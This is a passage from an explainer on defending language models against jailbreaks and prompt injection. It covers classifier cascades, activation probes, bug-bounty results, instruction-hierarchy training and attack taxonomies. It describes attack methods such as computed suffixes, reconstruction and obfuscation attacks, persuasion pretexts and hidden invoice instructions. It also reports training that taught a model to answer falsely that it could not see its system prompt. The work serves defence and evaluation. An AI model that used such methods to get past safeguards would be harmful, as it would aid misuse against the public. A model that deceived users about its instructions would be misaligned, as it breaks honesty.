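The last class is the computed suffix, a string of characters that the user adds to the end of a request. A program finds the string with the same kind of search used to make Llama Guard 3 block honest users, but keeps the changes that make a harmful answer more likely.

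### What a filter can look for

EchoLeak contained no harmful language for a filter to detect, because the assistant's failure was following instructions from the wrong source. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is usually the user, who is entitled to give the assistant instructions, so tracking where the text came from doesn't help. But because the content itself is forbidden, a classifier can check the answer for it, however the user obtained it.

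This gives the defender an advantage, because there are far more ways to ask for dangerous instructions than ways to write them down usefully. It isn't a complete solution, because the answer may be in code, or the user may split a harmful task into questions whose answers are individually harmless. Much scientific knowledge also has both good and bad uses, so someone has to decide which content to forbid.

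### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain school chemistry but may not help someone acquire restricted chemicals. The classifiers learn this boundary in four steps.

1. A model without refusal training writes requests in every category, with harmless and harmful answers.

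2. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and presenting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents further attacks.

3. The researchers train an input classifier to judge the user's request. They include many ordinary requests, so that it doesn't learn to block everything that mentions chemistry.

4. They train an output classifier to estimate, after each token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a limit, the answer stops there.

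The output classifier has to check an answer while the model is writing it, because users see the text immediately and it can't be withdrawn once they have read it. In one test, a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer, and one participant seemed to have bypassed the system until the researchers found the error.

The paper describes two versions of the system, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results:

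| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | People, for over 3,000 hours | Automated attacks |
| Result | No attack answered all ten questions | Attack success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Added computation | High | 23.7% |

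To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that works on nearly every question in a field. About 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level, though nine answered more than six. The most successful participant matched the full detail of an unguarded model on only six questions, counting all of their reports together. Many of the better scores came from rewording a question until it sounded innocent, or from very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. Sharma and colleagues think these answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

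But a system that refuses 44% of traffic is useless as a product. The later version fixed this, and people first attacked it soon after the paper came out. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page announcing the work, reports on a public challenge that February with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four had done so by the end of the seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

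The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally update them after a successful attack.

### Does a partial jailbreak matter?

When Anthropic announced the first results, Willison was disappointed that it had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He argued that a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

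Sharma and colleagues defend the goal by pointing out that making a weapon takes many steps, and that an amateur needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, which is what the best participant achieved. If the steps are independent, the chance of detailed answers to all of ten steps is

$$0.6^{10}\approx 0.6\%$$

This is only an illustration, because an attacker who gets stuck at one step can look elsewhere, and the ten questions differed widely in difficulty. Four reports answered the hardest and more than thirty answered the easiest. The argument also applies only to long projects. A fraudster needs just one fake invoice, so Willison's objection is right for that kind of harm.

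### Reading the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing found in the first design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, and the model reassembles them. In output obfuscation, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. The input classifier received only the scattered pieces, and the output classifier received only text that looked odd but harmless.

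Such disguises make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. An attacker may therefore get past the filter but receive a wrong answer. The difference between the two attacks suggests, however, that a better disguise could reduce accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, including any code the user has set up. It judges the request first, then keeps judging the answer in light of the request as the model writes. This exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, because a larger model now had to read the answers too.

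### A cheap check first

To reduce the cost, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front. It reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. A false alarm at this stage doesn't lead to a refusal, only to a closer look, so the first stage can afford to be overcautious. The average cost per exchange is

$$cost = c_1+e\times c_2$$

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first stage, *c*₂ the cost of the second, and *e* the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. In their first cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the average is

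$$0.33+0.10\times 1=0.43$$

That is less than half the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, so it was the obvious place to reduce compute next.

The final system's first stage is a probe. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The model uses them to choose the next token and then discards them. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

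$$score_t=w\cdot a_t+b$$

where *a*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, and *w* and *b* come from training. The higher the score, the more likely it is that the exchange is harmful. Since the model has already computed the activations, this costs almost nothing. By the researchers' estimate for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

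A single token can produce a misleadingly high score, so during training the software averages the scores of 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, and the probe estimates about a 20% chance of harm. The score of 8 alone would give an estimate of nearly 100%.

Another problem was that each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same innocent sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm towards 50% on those sentences. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens to which the probe assigned the highest probability of harm. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless and raise its estimate when the dangerous part begins.

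If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

$$score = 0.55\times probe + 0.45\times classifier$$

The probe and the classifier together did better than either alone. They tend to make different mistakes, probably because the probe works from the model's activations and the classifier works from the text. Anthropic also argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its activations.

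In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on 5.5% of exchanges. With the probe's cost close to zero, the sum becomes

$$0+0.055\times 1=0.055$$

This is about an eighth of 0.43, and Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold saving over the first cascade.

### Where the 40-fold saving comes from

The researchers compare four systems. They call an attack "high-risk" if it elicited answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

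| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in computation compares the final system with the exchange classifier (150/3.5 is about 43), which the researchers had built one stage earlier. That classifier used the most computation of the four. Compared with the earlier design, the reduction is about 29-fold, and part of it came from a newer classifier model and better software rather than from the cascade. Anthropic estimates that the system would add only about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4's traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

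The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. The final system let through one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.009 per thousand for the first cascade, a difference that could easily be chance. At the cascade's rate, that many attempts would produce 1.7 such attacks on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. At the earlier design's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty rules, the guarded models and some of the questions also changed between tests, which makes the rates harder to compare. The combined results of the three newer systems are better evidence that judging the whole exchange helps, with 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design.

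### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and Anthropic reports that none found a universal jailbreak. The test defined this as a single attack that gets answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards. All eight questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

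The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find and obtained answers to six or seven of the eight target questions. A footnote in the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions, so this attack was universal by that definition.

The test also provides little evidence about attackers with more time or better tools. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, though with substantial effort and automated help.

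### Five thousand refusals

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the number of exchanges the final system refuses out of 10 million is

$$10{,}000{,}000\times 0.0005=5{,}000$$

At 0.38%, the figure for the 2025 version, there would be 38,000 refusals. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two rates measure different things. The 0.38% was an increase of 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of a month's real traffic that the new classifiers flagged while running without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues' figure for the earlier design is 0.073%, or 7,300 refusals, which makes the drop about 32%. The exchange classifier and the first cascade both refused less than the final system.

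As with AdvGuard, attackers are so rare in real traffic that nearly all of the 5,000 are probably honest users. The refusals are spread unevenly, so a chemistry student may be refused several times while most users never will be. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' effect was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

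### A study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

The classifiers cover a few catastrophic subjects, but people use jailbreaks for many others. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, ranging from insults and copyright infringement to malware and child safety. An open-weight model without refusal training served as the attacker. The June 2026 study first covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1.

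There were four kinds of attack. Tree search tries several rewritten prompts at once and refines the promising ones. Repeated rewriting revises one prompt after each refusal. Persuasion uses a pretext in a single attempt. The fourth kind disguises the request in a fixed way, such as with an encoding or a standard role-play template.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
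| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search and persuasion together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Repeated rewriting (incomplete test) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The overall rates are 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5, each from 15,652 attempts. Fixed disguises, which were very effective in 2023, now almost never work on these two models. Developers seem to have extended safety training to the best-known encodings, but a good pretext still works on some models. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst, so a later version isn't necessarily safer. However, Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1 and considers the size of the difference uncertain.

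### How the study rechecked apparent successes

An automated judge can wrongly label an answer harmful because it opens cooperatively, so Franco checked every apparent success a second time. During an attack, a fast scorer flagged answers that looked harmful. Five judge models, each from a different company, then evaluated each flagged answer, which counted as a success only if at least four of them classified it as harmful.

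The second check removed many of the flagged answers, though the share that survived ranged from 15.5% to 93.8% depending on the attack and the target. The judges differed in strictness, with GPT-6 Astra Pro confirming 66.5% of the flagged answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. If all five judges had to agree, the overall rates would fall to 1.37% for Opus 4.8 and 0.82% for Fable 5. If three were enough, they would be 8.68% and 3.53%. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 at every threshold, so the ranking is much more reliable than either model's exact rate.

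Franco read a small sample of the answers, but no person checked them on a large scale. About a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with a refusal or a warning and then gave the harmful information. Anyone who judged only the first few lines would have scored these as refusals.

Fable 5's lead is partly due to empty replies, which can't be harmful. It returned text in 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that produced a reply, tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate on both models (9.74% on Fable 5 and 10.13% on Opus 4.8), but persuasion still succeeded less often on Fable 5 (0.69%, compared with 3.07%). Franco interprets the empty replies as the model declining to engage, though a filter at the provider could also produce them. Which of the two prevented the harm hardly matters to the public, but it matters a lot to a developer who wants fewer needless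 refusals.

### Single answers and master keys

A month later, the nonprofit FAR.AI published a result that seems to conflict with Franco's. It ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, using combinations of publicly known techniques (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. On the other two, FAR.AI had found none after spending more than $14,200.

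Both results can be true, because Franco counted single harmful answers on any subject, while FAR.AI looked for methods that worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers guard those fields most heavily, and a method that works once on a request for misinformation is no use there. FAR.AI calls its attacks basic, so the zeros show resistance to known techniques rather than to a determined expert.

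Neither count measures how much harm an answer could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a scale for jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what an attacker could already do scores zero on the first measure, which is the most important. The scale is a draft, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet.

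### Other layers

Developers can also train the model itself to reason about a written policy before it answers, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. Given the request for a fake invoice, the model would consider what the policy says about forged documents and whether a fraud course really needs one. This should work better against new disguises than memorised refusals do, because the model works from the rule. But because the model reasons about how the rule applies, a clever pretext may persuade it that the request is allowed.

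Another method trains the model to give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing. The fraud teacher would get a list of signs that an invoice is fake, but not a fake invoice. This gives honest users more help than a refusal would. The risk is the pattern Franco found, in which a model declines the request in its first sentence and fulfils it in the rest.

A provider can also monitor accounts, because finding a new jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, each of which may set off a classifier. Anthropic suggests that a provider could investigate users who repeatedly set off classifiers, and update the classifiers if it finds a weakness. Attackers can spread their attempts over several accounts, but that takes time and money.

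At most, these layers may only increase the resources an attacker needs. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), Apostol Vassilev of NIST has published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt defeats them. The proof doesn't include a method for finding the prompt or an estimate of how long a search would take. Vassilev recommends testing constantly, updating quickly and preparing to limit the damage, until finding a new attack takes more resources than attackers have.

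## Whether protection against one failure protects against another

Each of the defences so far targets one failure. Whether any of them could also protect against others depends on what causes the failures.

One view is that these failures happen because the model doesn't rank instructions by their source. A supplier whose hidden line in an invoice makes an assistant reply "APPROVED" and a user who gets the assistant to recite its system prompt have both made low-authority text override high-authority text. If this view is right, training a model to rank instructions should reduce several failures at once. The other view is that each failure depends on a different judgement. To resist injection, a model has to judge who is giving an instruction; to prevent leakage, what is secret; to stay accurate, what is relevant; and to refuse the right requests, what is harmful. A model could be good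 at one of these and bad at another, so each failure would need its own defence.

Recent sources differ on whether the same defence can work against different failures. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) says prompt injection is commonly attributed to the lack of a ranking among instructions, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends training models in this ranking to defend against jailbreaks. Iyer and colleagues, by contrast, write that harmful text and hijacked actions need fundamentally different defences, with content filters for harmful text and access control for hijacked actions.

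### Ranking instructions by source

The best-known attempt at a common defence is OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). *The Instruction Hierarchy* compares a language model to a computer on which every program runs with the full powers of the operating system. It proposes that models instead give the highest priority to the system prompt, then to the user's messages, and the lowest to the results of tools, such as web pages.

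The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher-ranked ones. If the system prompt sets up a car-sales assistant and the user asks for answers in Spanish, the assistant should switch to Spanish. If the user tells the assistant to sell a car for $1, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't continue while ignoring it.

The researchers made training examples for both cases:

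1. For instructions that fit, a language model wrote a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it up. The parts went into messages of different rank. The trained model learned to answer as if the whole request had been in the system prompt.

2. For instructions that conflict, the model learned to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. In tasks such as translation, the researchers obtained these answers by temporarily telling a model to treat any instructions in the text as part of the text. They threw out the examples where the injection worked anyway, then trained without the temporary instruction.

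3. For web browsing, another model learned to plant instructions in search results that misled the first. The right answer was the one from before the planting. At this stage Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore.

4. For leakage, the model learned to refuse requests for its system prompt but to answer harmless questions, such as whether it could use a browser.

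Some of the leakage examples taught the model to keep its system prompt secret by acting as if it couldn't see the prompt. When asked what the first message in the chat was, the model learned to answer, falsely, that it was the user's question.

### Attacks left out of training

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version trained similarly but without the ranking examples. Resistance improved on all their main tests, by as much as 63% for system prompt extraction. Describing the ranks in the system prompt, without the training, helped much less.

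The researchers deliberately left jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections through tools other than the browser out of the training. Resistance to these attacks also improved, by up to 34%, and by more than 30% for jailbreaks. Password extraction and injections through other tools closely resemble the attacks used in training, so the jailbreak result matters most for the view that these failures share a root.

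This evidence is weaker than it looks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction, in which case there is nothing to rank. They also write that in these tests they put the jailbreak text into the system message, which has the highest rank. If that description is right, ranking instructions perfectly would not have made a model resist the jailbreaks.

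The model may instead have learned to distrust text that looks like an attack. The false refusals fit this explanation. The trained model did worse on two sets of legitimate requests: harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, and innocent questions about the system prompt. The researchers expected more training data to solve this, and didn't expect ordinary users to notice it.

### A newer version with rules that software can check

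OpenAI's successor method adds a rank for developers between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also define the ranking exactly. Let *B* be the set of answers still allowed and *C* the set that satisfies the next instruction, going from the highest rank to the lowest:

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if the two sets have an answer in common}\\B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

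Suppose the invoice assistant's system prompt requires a three-sentence summary. The clerk asks for French, and the model can meet both requirements by writing the three sentences in French. Hidden in the invoice is an instruction to output only the word "APPROVED". The model ignores it because a one-word output can't be a three-sentence summary.

The training tasks are deliberately easy except for the conflict between instructions. A system message might require the word "kiwi" in every answer or forbid the model to reveal a PIN, and a short program checks whether the model complied. A second model writes lower-ranked messages meant to make the first model fail, using the result of each attempt to write the next. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the training because a program can't reliably grade them. They also included passwords that the system message describes as not confidential,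 and counted a refusal to reveal one as a failure.

They trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks. The table gives the share of cases in which the model behaved correctly:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Injection, OpenAI's own fixed attacks | 44% | 100% |
| Injection and conflicting instructions, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Leakage, a password game called Gandalf | 99% | 99% |
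| Leakage, answers that a maths tutor should withhold | 96% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 93.4% | 99.3% |

The leakage tests provide little evidence about the method, since the model was already nearly perfect on them before it was applied. Scores on difficult science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but the model's win rate against o1 in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

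The improvement on harmful requests depended on a safety policy in the system prompt. The researchers wrote one for each category, such as harassment or personal data, though a single policy for everything worked as well. With a policy in place, a harmful request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, which is the kind of conflict the model was trained to handle. Anthropic reports something similar for Claude Opus 5, which handled harmful requests better with its chat product's safety instructions in the system prompt than with no system prompt.

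This supports part of each view. One kind of training can make a model follow several kinds of rule, but someone still has to write the rules. Ranking can't determine whether a teacher of a fraud course should get a fake invoice. The policy has to specify that, as the constitution does for Anthropic's classifiers.

### Instructions that don't conflict

The rule above doesn't block injected instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones. Suppose the hidden line asks the assistant to end its summary by recommending early payment, instead of demanding "APPROVED". A three-sentence French summary can include that recommendation, so some answers satisfy both instructions, and under the rule the model should comply. EchoLeak was similar, because adding an image to an answer about parental leave doesn't contradict the question. A higher-ranked instruction could forbid such additions, but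 only if its author anticipated them.

Wallace and colleagues avoided this by having the model ignore every instruction in a tool result, but that doesn't work for an agent that has to carry out the instructions in a document. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* makes the same criticism about jailbreaks. It argues that the hierarchy is designed for contradictory instructions, so it doesn't cover attacks that contain no contradiction. The supplier's paragraph about last year's credit contains no instruction, so ranking instructions doesn't make the wrong total any less likely.

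Ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the training makes the model give more weight to text with a privileged label. An attacker who forges the label therefore benefits from the training. The label can also be wrong without forgery, as when the clerk pastes an invoice into a message. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers put the task in the system message and the outside text in the user message. This helps a translation service, but not a clerk whose message contains both a request and an invoice.

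A model can fail even with correct labels. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three mistakes: the model overlooks an instruction, ranks two instructions wrongly, or reasons correctly but gives an answer that doesn't comply. In a long conversation, the assistant might overlook the three-sentence limit, and better ranking wouldn't prevent that.

Developers continue to improve the training. The five-rank method in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* takes into account that some violations are worse than others. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) starts with two instructions for processing a text, such as putting it in capital letters and reversing the order of its words. Software carries out each instruction separately, and the model learns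 to prefer the answer that follows the higher-ranked one. This makes examples easy to produce, but they are all conflicts between instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats injection, prompt extraction and jailbreaks as failures of ranking when they lead to behaviour that conflicts with higher-ranked instructions.

### Clutter that made some models refuse more jailbreaks

Lee and colleagues, who built NoisyBench, found a case where something that made a model worse at one task didn't make it worse at another. If the four failures had one cause, such cases should be uncommon. They took harmful requests from StrongREJECT and HarmBench, rewrote them with two known jailbreaking methods, and added random documents or chats to the context. They left out misleading text because models often refused to write it for harmful requests.

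The table gives the average refusal rate over the two collections. A higher rate is better here, because every request was harmful.

| Model | No added text | Random documents | Random chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 49.0% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.0% | 42.0% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 38.7% | 37.6% | 43.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.3% | 75.9% | 79.9% |

Lee and colleagues report increases of 28.6% and 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are relative to its original rate of 38.1%, so the rate rose by about 11 and 5 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with random documents, they give 43.0%, but the harmonic mean of the two underlying results, 45.4% and 39.0%, is 42.0%, so there was no increase.

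The same kinds of added text that lowered all four models' average NoisyBench scores also made Gemini 2.5 Pro harder to jailbreak. Its refusals of harmless requests stayed about the same or fell, so it wasn't just refusing more of everything. Lee and colleagues suggest that the added text makes the signs of a jailbreak stand out. A simpler possibility is that the jailbreaks were fixed texts, written to work without thousands of words of other material around them. An attacker who knew about the added text could adjust the wording.

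The size of the effect is uncertain. Most of the rates are whole numbers or match fractions of 99, which suggests about a hundred requests from each collection. With samples that small, a five-point change could easily be chance, and the losses for gpt-oss-120b could be too, though the 15-point increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash probably isn't. The experiment still shows that the two measurements can move in opposite directions, so an operator who judged Gemini 2.5 Pro by its refusals alone might conclude that irrelevant documents improved it.

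### Models that resist one attack and not another

Comparisons between models also suggest that protection against one failure doesn't ensure protection against another. In Anthropic's automated audit, Claude Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested. But Claude Sonnet 5 was harder to hijack in a browser than Opus 5 when neither model had added safeguards.

In the same browser tests, attacks hijacked Claude Opus 5 less than one-eighth as often as they did its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but Anthropic describes the two models as comparable on tests of harmful requests. Whatever made Opus 5 harder to hijack did not similarly improve its answers to harmful requests. This may be partly because both models already did well on single harmful requests, which left less room to improve.

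The contrast is larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but on Gray Swan's injection benchmark an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against it ten times as often as against Opus 5. Different organisations ran these tests, and filters around the model may have stopped the jailbreaks, so the contrast may reflect Sol's safeguards more than the model itself. In either case, an operator evidently can't rely on safeguards that stop jailbreaks to stop injections as well.

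The same model can do well against more than one failure. Of the four models in the refusal experiment, gpt-oss-120b refused the most jailbreaks and also lost the least accuracy to misleading text. This doesn't prove that the two failures have a common cause, because a careful developer may have worked on each separately.

### What researchers attack, and what benchmarks test

An audit from May 2026 gives a rough idea of how far ranking could help. Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks used a language model to collect attacks from 932 papers. They sorted the attacks into 507 types, 106 of which they added themselves because no paper in the collection mentioned them. Each type has a target and a technique, and they define each technique by the defence that would stop it.

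Two of the six techniques depend on the model's failure to rank text by source. One is overriding instructions, which a perfect instruction hierarchy would stop. The other is indirect injection, which a model would resist if it perfectly separated the system's, the user's and outsiders' text. Adding these two together for each target gives the last column:

| Attacker's target | Attack types | Share of all types | Types that perfect ranking should stop |
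|---|---|---|---|
| Get past safety rules | 377 | 74.4% | 78 (21%) |
| Take control of the system or its tools | 68 | 13.4% | 54 (79%) |
| Steal information | 35 | 6.9% | 10 (29%) |
| Disrupt the service | 27 | 5.3% | 17 (63%) |
| All | 507 | 100% | 159 (31%) |

By this count, the lack of a ranking among instructions contributes to all four kinds of attack but accounts for most types in only two. Most attacks on safety rules instead use persuasion or disguise, and a model that ranks its instructions correctly can still be misled by a false story about a fraud course.

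The last column is approximate. Iyer and colleagues classify CatAttack's irrelevant sentences, such as one about how much cats sleep, as overriding instructions. These sentences don't override any instructions, so the 63% is too high. The 29% may be too low, because they list no type of information theft through indirect injection, which is how EchoLeak worked. The numbers also count types of attack, not how often anyone uses them or how much damage they do. The 74.4% therefore mostly reflects what researchers have studied. That emphasis is changing, with attacks on safety rules falling from 92% of the distinct attacks in papers from late 2023 to 74% in early 2026.

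Iyer and colleagues then checked which combinations of target and technique three leading benchmarks cover. HarmBench tests only attempts to get past safety rules. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test indirect injections that hijack tools or steal data. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two combinations, so the researchers' claim that the three benchmarks do not overlap is true only of HarmBench and the other two.

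A good result on HarmBench is therefore no evidence about injection, and one on AgentDojo is no evidence about jailbreaks. Together the three benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 combinations, and three more that the researchers checked add none. All six omit service disruption and direct requests for the system prompt.

### Why one score misleads

The three benchmarks cover 25% of the combinations but about 80% of the attack types, because they test the combinations that researchers have studied most. A developer could quote either figure as the benchmarks' coverage.

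A single score for robustness has the same problem. Suppose a tester draws attacks in proportion to the 507 types, so that 74.4% are attempts to get past safety rules. Model A stops 95% of those and 50% of all other attacks. Model B stops 80% and 90%. Their scores are

$$A=0.744\times 95+0.256\times 50=83.5$$

$$B=0.744\times 80+0.256\times 90=82.6$$

Model A comes out ahead. But a firm whose assistant reads outsiders' email would be much safer with Model B, because anyone can send the assistant an email and few employees want to jailbreak it. A public chatbot without tools or private data might be better off with Model A. No single set of weights solves this, because the right weights depend on what the model is used for.

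False refusals make a combined score even less reliable, because a model can become more resistant to attacks while becoming less helpful to honest users. Guo and colleagues trained one version of their model without the tasks that penalise needless refusals. Its average resistance to attacks rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, and its safety score also rose, but its helpfulness score on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

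An operator needs a separate result for each failure that matters in the application, measured with and without an attack. For the invoice assistant, these results are how often a hidden line makes it follow the attacker's instructions, how often stray figures change the total, and how often it rejects a normal invoice. Its jailbreak rate matters more if suppliers can question it through the portal than if only the clerks can use it.

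### One search method, several attacks

Attackers can reuse more of their work than defenders can. An automated search for attacks proposes texts and scores the results, so an attacker can look for a different failure by changing only the scoring. Iyer and colleagues note that the same method for computing strings of characters can produce a jailbreak or a prompt injection. They list 77 methods of finding attacks separately from the attacks themselves.

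On some tasks, the attacking model in *IH-Challenge* looks for a message that makes the target disclose its system prompt or a PIN, and on others for one that makes it swear or use banned words. The procedure is the same, and only the program that checks the answer changes. An attacker who has built a good search for leaks can therefore probably use it against a model's refusals with little extra work. A defender can't simply reuse a leak filter to block harmful answers, because training it to recognise a leaked prompt doesn't train it to recognise dangerous chemistry.

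Defenders need to test their own systems with the same searches, because defences tested only on fixed attacks have often done much worse against attackers who adapt. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini and revise their attacks after each failure. These people succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks before the model's training and 11.7% afterwards. When the trained model also checked whether its own answer had broken the ranking, they succeeded on 7.1%.

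The training therefore made attacks much harder, but the trained model fell far short of its perfect score on OpenAI's fixed injections. The tasks were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable. An automated attacker's success rate also kept rising when the researchers let it learn from its results against the finished model.
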